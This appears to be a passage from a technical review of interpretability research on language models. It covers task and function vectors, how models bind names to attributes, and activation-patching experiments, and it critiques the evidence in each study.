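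Their sample outputs suggest that translating by a constant can switch a model to a new task without supplying the information from the image needed to answer correctly. In one example, they gave the image model LLaVA-OneVision pictures with the question "What is the capital of France?" and mapped the state toward "How many people are in this image?" Without intervention, the model always answered "Paris". With translation, every answer shown was "two", whatever the picture.

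Rotation with uniform scaling produced answers that varied with the picture, and in five of the seven examples the number matched the one the real state gave. The map is the same for every picture, so the final token's state must have contained information about the number of people even when the question was about France. Seven examples are weak evidence, but they show that answers can improve without any change in which inputs lie closest together. Later layers depend on particular directions, so rotating the cloud of states can matter as much as changing its shape.

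Each cloud contains the final-token states of many inputs, so these results do not measure how much of a prompt's effect is a mean shift across tokens. The intervention also changes only one token's state at one layer, and all other tokens keep the states they had under the first question. A large translation at that position is unsurprising, since the question changes in the same way for every story.

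The same kind of experiment could test the text's tokens directly. In the template for one of the models, OPT-2.7B, the question comes before the text, so it can affect the activations at the text's tokens. If the questions were the same length, those tokens would also keep their positions. Researchers could then split the change at those tokens into a mean shift and remainders, and patch in each part separately.

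## Can one vector carry a task learned from examples?

A language model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it continues with "Yellow", although the prompt contains no instruction to name colors. The examples occupy many tokens and the model predicts the answer from the last one, so information about the task must reach that token. The last token might hold a single compact summary of the task, or the information might stay at the example tokens until attention retrieves it.

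### Replacing the examples with one hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson tested the first possibility in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer as the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The dummy query keeps the answer for corn out of the vector. The second prompt has no examples, so the vector is the later layers' only source of information about the task.

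The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, verb forms and capital cities, on models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, while the short prompt alone reached 10–20%. Results varied by task. On English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 0.76 with examples and 0.26 with the vector, but on naming the next letter of the alphabet, GPT-J scored 0.86 with examples and 1.00 with the vector.

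In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of a different task at the last arrow. This single vector usually overrode the examples. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

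### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) builds the vector from the outputs of a few attention heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to find these heads. For each task, the experimenter averages each head's output over many prompts with correct examples, then shuffles the answers in new prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The experimenter scores each head by replacing only its output with its average and measuring how much the replacement helps the model recover the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over 37 tasks, using 100 prompts per task.

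The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Adding it to the last token's hidden state in an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task. Hendel and colleagues' vector is a whole hidden state that replaces another, whereas a function vector is averaged over prompts and added to the existing state. A function vector isn't a difference of means, because no second mean is subtracted.

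More than one set of heads can be used to build the vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads whose outputs deviate most from a prediction of their average behavior, and builds the vector from those deviations. On one task, both methods selected ten heads, but only two were the same. The original method scored 0.27 and the new one 0.37, while the original heads with the new deviations scored 0.40.

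Researchers still use both kinds of vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extend function vectors from examples to short instructions. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, train the vector instead of extracting it. They find that later layers propagate its effect largely linearly, even though they are nonlinear. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, object that researchers have judged such vectors only by accuracy, which gives limited insight into their quality.

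### A single blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector acts like one worked example blended from the originals. The paper's 2026 version calls this a "representative" example. Their argument starts with a simplified transformer, without softmax in its attention, that learns to infer a linear map y = Wx from examples. Each example has three tokens, one each for x, an arrow and y. They prove that the training loss has stationary points at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at each arrow. The proof restricts the form of the weight matrices and doesn't show that training ends at such a point, but the weights of the models they trained had the predicted pattern.

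Given examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), one attention layer of this kind estimates W as a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. If an injected vector supplies only the weighted sums x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ, the estimate becomes ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so it maps every input x to (x̄ · x)ȳ, a multiple of ȳ.

Suppose the examples are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). The sum Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, so it maps each input to its correct output. Averaging the examples first gives x̄ = ȳ = (½, ½), and the resulting map ȳx̄ᵀ sends both inputs to (¼, ¼) because the averages don't preserve which output belonged to which input.

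Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one map can swap two nonzero vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x. Write the map as W = abᵀ, and suppose Wx = y and Wy = x. Then x and y are both multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. It follows that x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c² = 1 and c is 1 or −1. Conversely, W = xxᵀ/‖x‖² works if y = x, and its negative works if y = −x.

To look for this limit in a real model, they mixed tasks with their inverses. In the letter-case version, the examples are a → A, B → b and c → C, and the model has to switch the case of the next letter whichever way it goes. These are the accuracies of Llama-7B with ten examples and with a task vector:

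| Task | Forward: examples / vector | Reverse: examples / vector | Mixed: examples / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
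| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

Letter case is the clearest failure, because the examples alone give perfect accuracy. With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. On French, the gap between the vector and the examples is harder to interpret, because the examples work poorly in the mixed task. Dong and colleagues explain the two successes by the exceptions in the proof, treating copying as y = x and antonyms as y = −x.

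The results support a limit on task vectors, but not this explanation for it. A rank-one map sends all inputs to one line, so it can satisfy Wx = x only for inputs on that line. It could not copy the whole alphabet or turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals. Llama-7B does both with a task vector, so its weights must supply most of the mapping from input to output. The proof also requires exact equality, whereas a model only has to give the right token the highest score. In the two-vector example, weights of 1 and −1 produce a rank-one map that sends (1, 0) to (−1, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, −1), so the largest coordinate is correct both times.

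A simpler explanation is that the vector selects an operation the model has already learned. "Copy" and "give the opposite" are each the same operation in both directions, but "capitalize" and "make lowercase" are different operations. If the dummy query is a lowercase letter, the state at the last arrow may already contain the instruction to capitalize, which would be wrong for about half of the new letters and would give the observed accuracy of near 0.5. Sorting the errors by whether the dummy and the new letter had the same case would test this.

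Dong and colleagues' comparison of a task vector to a single example also fits their simplified transformers better than it fits real models. In the simplified ones, a task vector did about as well as one example. In Llama-13B, a task vector used without examples scored higher than one real example in four of five categories, such as 85% against 56% on grammar tasks. This makes the comparison less informative but does not refute the proposal, because a blend of ten examples could be more useful than a typical single one.

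If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should work better. In Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues overwrote every arrow in a prompt containing examples, using a task vector from a different prompt for each arrow. Compared with overwriting only the last arrow, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points on the mixed tasks, but slightly lowered it on translation when the prompt had one, two or three examples. The experiment is a weak test of whether arrangement matters, because every vector came from the same position in a prompt for the same task, which made them several estimates of one vector rather than vectors with different roles.

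### Rules that need several examples

One example is nearly enough to convey "name the capital", since the model already knows the capitals, but an arbitrary rule requires more. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*), Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B strings of letters labeled 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. The model needed more than seven examples to exceed 80% accuracy on this task, whereas a single example raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%.

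They compared two patches. The first inserted a task vector at the last token. The second copied the hidden states at the answers of all the examples into a prompt with equally many examples but random answers. The table gives accuracies for several such rules, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Rule | Real examples | Averaged task vector | States at all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length, only the letters a and b | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
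| String length, all letters | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 examples | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same, 16 examples | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that task vectors do not exist for these rules and that patching the answers always works better, but their results are less clear-cut. On digits, the averaged task vector did slightly better than patching the answers. On strings made up only of a and b, it achieved more than a third of the improvement over guessing that real examples gave, while patching the answers achieved a little over half.

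The second patch also transfers far more information, because it copies a whole hidden state for each example. It may therefore simply supply the original examples again. To test this, Zheng and colleagues took the answer states and removed the directions that encode string length. This hurt accuracy in early layers but made little difference in the middle layers, where the patch works best. They infer that the middle-layer states contain something more abstract than the string and its label. But the removal was linear, so the states could still encode length nonlinearly.

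For capitals, both patches worked, but patching the answer tokens worked best in earlier layers than patching the last token. This suggests that the answer tokens first gather information about their own examples, and attention then collects it at the last token. The two patches would then capture the same information at different stages. Even if the answer tokens hold different pieces of a rule, their arrangement may not matter, because attention could add the pieces up, as in Grant and colleagues' counting model.

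### Several vectors, one at a time

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for task vectors at other tokens. Their prompts mark each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these markers once the model had seen a full example. Vocabulary differences do not fully explain this, since accuracy stayed high on nine tasks that used the same words. Yet copying a marker's state to the same marker in a prompt without examples almost never made the model perform the task, except at the colon just before the answer.

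Li and colleagues partly restored performance on some tasks by moving the state of the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, so the markers do have some effect. A transfer between matching tokens may fail because later layers cannot use the state at that position, even if it contains the necessary information.

The vector at the final colon was less successful on counting than on other tasks. In all three models, it recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave on questions such as how many of three words are colors. Function vectors did not help with counting. They worked for simpler tasks on Qwen3 models but not at all on Gemma 3, possibly because of how Gemma normalizes its hidden states.

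Li and colleagues also combined unrelated tasks. For example, "upper, Greece, artists" → "lower, Athens, artistes" requires an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The vector from the final colon usually produced only the first answer. They also replaced the state of the comma before a later answer with the state of the matching comma in a prompt with examples. This gave 20–46% accuracy on that answer, depending on the model, and at most 2% on any answers after it. Using the colon's state instead gave less than 1%.

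These models therefore seem to prepare each part of the task shortly before they need it. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They tested 3,096 tasks on Llama-3-8B and found that complex tasks relied on separate vectors for their parts. A single vector at one token cannot reproduce this behavior. But the behavior is not evidence for a configuration in which the relative positions of the vectors matter, because one vector at each comma, used once and then replaced, would be enough to produce it.

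### One position or all of them

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) make the strongest claim for storage across tokens. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a target task, such as writing a word twice, and replaced some hidden states with states from prompts for a source task, such as writing a word in capitals. They measured transfer as the share of answers that were then correct for the source task.

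Patching a single position gave 0% in all 28 layers, even where a probe identified the task every time. Patching all the example tokens after layer 8 gave 96% (95% confidence interval 87–99%). Patching only the output part of each example gave 94%, while patching only the input parts or only the last example gave 0%.

The 96% is for one pair of tasks, capitals into repeated words. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs of their eight tasks, but the figures they list for the individual pairs average 12%. Forty-three pairs showed no transfer. Replications on three other models used the same favorable pair, with ten test inputs each, and gave 40%, 60% and 90%.

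The low mean is partly unfair to the method, because many of the pairs make little sense. If the model receives a word and the source task is doubling a number, there is no correct answer to transfer. In the other direction, putting a number in capitals leaves it unchanged, so the reported 100% for capitals into doubling may only mean that the model copied the number. Four of the tasks take ordinary words as input, and any of them can apply to another's queries:

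| Source task | Into capitals | Into first letter | Into repeated word | Into word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | – | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| First letter | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated word | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Word length | 100% | 0% | 50% | – |

The mean of these 12 pairs is 35%. Patching the examples can change the task, but it fails more often than it succeeds, even among comparable tasks.

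The failure of single positions also applies only to those Cheng and Zhang tested: the last token of the last example, a separator and the first token of the query. None of these appears to be the final token before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues' vectors overrode competing examples, so the two results do not conflict.

At the positions Cheng and Zhang did test, the rest of the prompt can outweigh a single patch. The output parts of the five examples total about 19 tokens. At layer 8, an average of 38% of the first query token's attention goes to them, or about 2% each. Changing one of them leaves the other 18 showing the target task. Patching 10 of the 19 gave only 10% transfer, and patching all of them gave 90%. Cheng and Zhang take this as a sign that every output position contributes necessary information, but the same threshold would appear if every position held the same information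 and the unpatched positions outweighed the patched ones.

They also added noise to single positions. Noise at the last token of the last example had no effect, which fits the idea that the examples repeat one another. Noise at the first token of the query reduced accuracy by 53–100% when it was added in the first half of the network. But that token contains at least part of the word the model has to transform, so destroying it would disrupt any task, whether or not it also contains information about which task to do.

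### Repetition or arrangement?

If the arrangement of the patched states matters, shuffling their positions should stop the transfer. Cheng and Zhang report in their main text that it does, with 0% for shuffled positions. But in their table, patching capitals into repeated words still gives 55% when shuffled, compared with 95% in the correct order, and they acknowledge this partial success in an appendix. The zeros come from five other pairs, which gave at most 10% even in the correct order, so shuffling could reduce transfer only slightly.

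More than half of the effect therefore survived in the only pair that could test it. The loss of 40 points does not prove that order matters for the task, because a state taken from a colon may work badly in an answer's position. Cheng and Zhang suggest that shuffling works partly because some states happen to land in compatible positions, but it could work without that coincidence if all the output states carry much the same signal.

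The patched values also favor repetition. Cheng and Zhang averaged each position over ten prompts with different words, rather than copying the states of one source prompt. In the ladder of interventions, this is one averaged vector per token, so success shows that fixed values are enough. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each word. Since all five examples demonstrate the same task, the averages at the five answers could be nearly the same vector. Positions match only approximately across prompts, because words split into different numbers of tokens.

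The experiment lacks a control that adds the same vector at every output token. To compute this vector, researchers could average the source task's states over both prompts and output positions, do the same for the target task, and subtract the target mean from the source mean. Adding it would move the centroid of the output states to where the source task would put it, without changing their configuration. If transfer stays near 94%, the result is a mean shift over the output tokens, and patching many positions works because it repeats the same signal often enough.

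If the shared vector fails, a second version could use one vector for each role in an example, such as the word "Output", the colon and the answer, and repeat those vectors in all five examples. If this worked, it would mean that the tokens within an example need different shifts but the examples are interchangeable. There would be reason to think that the model uses an arrangement across the examples only if this version also failed while the 19 separate averages still worked.

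## How do models record which item belongs with which?

The texts "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and "Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France." contain the same words. A model that kept only the sum or average of the word vectors would have the same vector for both, so it could not determine where Bob lives. To do that, it needs what researchers call binding, a record of which name goes with which country.

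A model can keep such a record by marking the tokens. Suppose it adds a vector b₀ to the name and country in the first sentence of each text, and b₁ to those in the second. France then has the same mark as Alice in the first text and as Bob in the second. Attention from a later token can pick out Bob's country because only that country has the same mark as Bob.

The marks do not help the average. In both texts the names and countries add up to Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + 2b₀ + 2b₁, so the centroid of the four tokens is the same and the pairing is entirely in their configuration. (Multiplying vectors would be different. If Alice and France are 1, and Bob and Thailand are −1, the products of the pairs sum to 2 in the first text and to −2 in the second.)

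### Marks that have to match

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models use such marks, which they call binding vectors. In their main experiments, LLaMA 30B read about two people and two countries, then had to name the city where one of the people lives. The text identifies each city only by its country, as in "the capital city of France", so the model has to find the right country and recall its capital.

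Researchers first tested a text that linked Alice to France and Bob to Thailand. They replaced France's whole hidden states in every layer with those of the first country in another text, such as Italy, and kept the states of later tokens fixed. The model then placed Alice in Rome and Bob still in Bangkok. Italy was paired with a different person in its original text, so its states must have contained something that linked it to the first name in any list.

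The token's position does not seem to be that link. LLaMA applies rotary position encoding in each layer, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its hidden state. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names, or of the two countries, barely affected the answers. Moving a country to a later position made it somewhat more likely to be the answer for both names.

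Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that the mark is simply added. Counting from zero, the k-th name and the k-th country have the states

f_E(name) + b_E(k) and f_A(country) + b_A(k).

The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) need not be equal, as long as the model treats them as a match. The difference between the two country marks, Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0), was estimated by subtracting the state of the first country in one text from the state of the second country in another, then averaging over 500 samples. The particular countries average out and the difference between the marks remains. This is a difference of means between countries listed second and countries listed first, with a separate vector for each layer.

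Adding Δ to France and subtracting it from Thailand should swap their marks. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text, after correcting for answers the model favored regardless of the question.

| Change | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' marks | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' marks | 0.00 | 0.01 |
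| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| The same three changes with random vectors of equal length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Each mark is thus an additive shift that averaging can find, but the pairing depends on the match between a name's mark and a country's, not on either mark alone. The countries have the same hidden states whether the experimenter swaps only their marks or the names' marks too, but the model gives opposite answers in the two cases.

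Swapping two marks also does not shift the mean, because the changes Δ and −Δ cancel. Estimating a separate vector for each token from other prompts therefore preserves almost the whole effect, while also averaging over the two countries would remove it.

Random vectors are a weak control here too, but Feng and Steinhardt ran a stronger test on texts with three people. They subtracted the estimated differences so that all three pairs had the same mark, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). Restoring the task's own marks then gave 0.88, while adding random vectors instead gave 0.31. Three distinct vectors are therefore not enough unless they lie along directions that the model compares.

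Marks from other tasks did work. Those from texts that list all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, and those from texts about colored shapes gave 0.71. The first result also shows that a name and its country do not have to appear in the same clause.

### Order, and a second index

The marks seem to record the order in which items appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes. In one text, Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, they found a direction along which the boxes line up in order of mention. Moving Box Z's representation one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and moving it two steps made the model answer "map".

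A third step should have given the fourth object, but in this text the model output "map" again. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next one.

A single order number is not enough when each item has several attributes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies this case using short stories about three items and four relations. For example, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio has four other countries for the same relations. Every country gets two indices, one for the item and one for the relation. Turkey is (1, 3), and the country the radio is exported to is (2, 3).

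To find where the model keeps these indices, they recorded the hidden states of the attributes (here, the countries) at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct. They then applied partial least squares, which looks for directions in which the hidden states vary together with the two indices. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices closely. In the plane of the first two, the attributes form a grid with a cell for each pair of indices. (This grid is a pattern in the hidden states, unlike the written-out grid of YES and NO markers.)

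The attributes still lined up by relation when the stories mentioned the relations in a different order for the second and third items, so the relation index does not just count words. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar positions, so the index does not depend on order alone.

In the causal tests, the question gave one example and asked for the matching answer, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". Perm is where Sean lives now, so the answer is Berlin, where Jose lives now. Dai and colleagues moved Berlin's hidden state across the plane and recorded Berlin's logit, which was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the attributes' states within the subspace lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect.

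They also changed the indices in the question. They estimated the average difference between neighboring indices and added it to the state of "Perm" to change the relation, or to the state of "Jose" to change the person. In both cases, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the answer in the neighboring cell rose.

The evidence that the grid carries over between subjects is weaker. Directions fitted to one kind of story, such as stories about jobs, often predicted the indices poorly in another. Predictions improved after Dai and colleagues added the average difference between the two kinds of story, but their formula uses a separate average for each cell. Choosing the right one requires knowing the indices in advance, and adding it moves each cell's mean to the right place by construction. Using one vector for all cells would be a fairer test.

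### How a question finds its answer

Marks on the items are useful only if the model can retrieve the right one when it answers a question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In the paper's stories, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

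They call the process a lookback. The model copies a mark to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information that the model may need, and the other, the pointer, sits at a later token. When the later token's query matches the address, attention brings the information forward. In these stories it happens twice:

1. The characters and containers have order marks, which the model copies to the token of the drink. The question brings matching marks to the last token, which uses them to retrieve the drink's own order mark.
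2. The last token uses the drink's order mark to retrieve the drink itself.

To separate the two steps, Prakash and colleagues used a story in which the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, with a question whose answer was coffee. They then replaced the last token's activations with those from another story, where the answer was tea, the first drink. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was the correct answer in neither story. At that stage, the last token held the information "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

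In another experiment, they replaced the hidden states of both drinks with those of the same words from a version with the two sentences in the opposite order. Only the words' marks changed, but the model switched to the other drink, most consistently at layers 33–38. This closely resembles Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of marks.

The two accounts are compatible, because a mark that the model copies from a name to a country would behave in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments like a mark that the model gave to both. Lookback adds that, once the first step is complete, the part of the pairing needed to answer this question is in a single hidden state rather than spread over several tokens. Patching that one token is enough to change the answer.

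But order may not be all that the last token uses. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed pairs of prompts in which three kinds of information lead to different answers:

- The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves.
- The other text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves.

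Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token's state from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the state contains the position of the right clause, which is the second, the answer becomes "jam". If it contains the name in the question, Ann, the answer becomes "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. They call this the lexical mechanism. If it contains a pointer to the answer "pie", the answer becomes "pie", which they call the reflexive mechanism.

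The reflexive result could also mean that the state already contained the answer. The control for this was a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original text. Patching at the same layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The state at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer to the answer, and the original text had nothing for it to point to.

A pointer is useful because attention runs only backward. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state of "Tim" can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name whose state contains "tea", but it can go to "tea", whose state can hold a pointer to "Tim". The experiments fit this explanation, since the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last.

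The lexical mechanism conflicts with Feng and Steinhardt's claim that a country's state contains only the country and an abstract mark. If Italy's state also contained the name of its old partner, moving that state to Alice's sentence should have caused errors. It did not, but with only two pairs, the order marks may have been strong enough to determine the answer alone.

Feng and Steinhardt themselves found a case without abstract marks, in a multiple-choice task where the options came before the question. The prompt labeled "Negative" C and "Positive" A. They replaced only the hidden states at the end of each option's word and the space after it, using states from a prompt with the labels swapped. The words and their order were the same in both prompts, so an abstract mark would have been the same too. But the patch reversed almost all the answers, so the option's state must have contained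 its label.

### Order as relative size

The marks described so far are vectors that the model adds to an item. *Order by Scale* (2025) found a different method in a small attention-only transformer performing a controlled toy task. This transformer stores an ordered pair in one vector, as a weighted sum of the two items, and the relative sizes of the weights encode the order.

An average can record the order of its items if its weights are unequal, and attention produces unequal weights. For example, suppose the items are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and whichever comes first gets a weight of 0.7 while the other gets 0.3. The two orders then give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), whereas equal weights give (0.5, 0.5) for both.

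A follow-up on the same toy model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), used a sparse autoencoder to look for a feature that tracks these weights. One feature's strength correlated at 0.807 with how much more attention the first item received than the second, so recording only whether the feature was present would have missed the order. Rescaling this feature swapped the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active.

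Relative size would not easily record which country belongs with Alice and which with Bob. If names have weight 0.7 and countries 0.3, the sum is 0.7(Alice + Bob) + 0.3(France + Thailand) for both pairings. Four different weights would distinguish them, such as 0.4 for Alice, 0.3 for France, 0.2 for Bob and 0.1 for Thailand. But with more items, the gaps between the weights would have to shrink. So far the evidence for this method comes only from the toy model.

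### What happens with more items

Most of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments and all of Prakash and colleagues' used two items, so every item was either first or last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 clauses. When the patched position was at the start or end of a 20-clause list, position almost entirely determined the answer. When it was in the middle, the model chose the item at that position only about 20% of the time. Otherwise, it chose the items that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to, or items near the patched position.

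The decline was gradual as the list grew from 3 to 20 clauses. The difference between the middle and the ends appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained to read an item's place in the list also became less accurate as lists grew longer, especially in the middle.

To summarize these results, they fitted a formula for the logit of each item i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex (if i = i_L) + w_ref (if i = i_R).

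Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that position, the name in the question and the pointer each lead to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P. Its width σ and the other two weights vary with the place in the list. An item one place from i_P gets 14% of the curve's peak when σ is 0.5 and 88% when σ is 2.

The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the probabilities of Gemma-2-2B's answers after patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predicting only the item at the patched position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability, because it gives no probability to items at nearby positions.

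The 20% figure comes from patches that deliberately set the mechanisms against one another, so it doesn't measure the model's ordinary accuracy. In normal use, all three mechanisms lead to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the item those two mechanisms picked. A blurred position should therefore cause errors mainly when the other mechanisms are weak too.

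Long texts may create that situation. When filler sentences lengthened the text to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, except for the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

The other accounts make less definite predictions. The table lists what each would predict if more items had to share the same range of marks or weights.

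| Account | Most items tested | Likely error with more items |
|---|---|---|
| Matching binding vectors | 3 pairs | confusing pairs whose marks are close together |
| Order along one direction | 7 pairs | answering with the attribute of a neighboring item |
| Grid of two indices | 3 items with 4 relations each | right relation but neighboring item, or the reverse |
| Lookback | 2 characters and 2 containers | none specified, but an error in either of two retrievals would spoil the answer |
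| Mixed mechanisms | 20 clauses | choosing a nearby item, mostly in the middle of the list |
| Relative size | one ordered pair | confusing items whose weights are nearly equal |

Some direct evidence supports the first prediction. Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs artificial marks, made by combining natural ones in different proportions. LLaMA-13B kept the pairs apart when the marks were far from each other and performed at chance when the marks were close. The result does not show that natural marks move closer together as a list grows.

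Recall declines smoothly as the number of items grows. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that assign a task to each of K people, then asked for one person's task. They defined a model's capacity as the K at which accuracy is halfway between its one-item level and chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling the number of parameters raised capacity by about 77%.

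Capacity depends on more than model size. A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave capacities from 3 to 24, the highest value it could measure. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 while their size increased 29-fold, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 24. The measured capacity also depends on the test, since OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 on the coarser test and 38 on the other.

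Ravulapalli and Chadha note that their comparisons of internal geometry do not establish a mechanism. Accuracy averaged over the whole list cannot establish one either, because any of these accounts could produce a gradual decline. The wrong answers would be more informative. If order marks blur, the model's wrong answers should mostly belong to neighboring items, and errors should be more common in the middle of the list than at its ends. If the model instead loses the link between a name and its attribute, errors should depend less on the item's position.

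## Does restoring the arrangement of tokens restore a relation?

The pairing of two names with two countries is a small relation. Kobrosly's *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* studies larger ones in the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). It makes the most direct comparison yet between moving a centroid and restoring a configuration. Kobrosly first looks for a geometric pattern that appears when tokens belong to the same relation. In a separate task, Kobrosly patches the YES and NO markers of a grid, changing either their centroid or their configuration, and measures how the model's answer changes.

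### The signs of determinants

"Ann gives the book to Bob" is a relation with three arguments: a giver, a gift and a receiver. If a prompt contains several such relations, an experimenter can compare true triples with mixed ones, such as Ann, the book and the receiver from another sentence. Kobrosly's diagnostic measures whether true triples are arranged more consistently than mixed ones.

The first step is a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a prompt's hidden states vary. Keeping the first k directions gives each token k coordinates. The coordinates of k tokens, in the order of their roles, form a k × k matrix. For three tokens, the determinant of this matrix is the volume of the box that the three vectors span, with a sign that indicates their handedness. Swapping two tokens reverses the sign.

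The sign of any one determinant is arbitrary, because reversing one of the directions reverses every sign in the prompt. Kobrosly therefore measures how consistent the signs are. If a share p of them is positive, their entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all signs agree and 1 when half are positive. The diagnostic is the difference D = H(mixed) − H(true).

Suppose the giver, gift and receiver of one relation have the coordinates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and those of another have (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both determinants are 1, so the true triples have an entropy of 0. Of the six mixed triples, the four that take the giver and the gift from different relations have a determinant of −1, and the other two have a determinant of 1. The entropy of the mixed triples is therefore 0.92, and so is D. The minus signs act like a binding mark that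 a giver shares with its gift.

The sign of the determinant depends on where the three tokens lie relative to the origin as well as on how they differ from one another, so it does not measure configuration in the strict sense. Subtracting the tokens' centroid from each of them leaves three vectors that sum to zero. These vectors lie in a plane, so their determinant is always zero.

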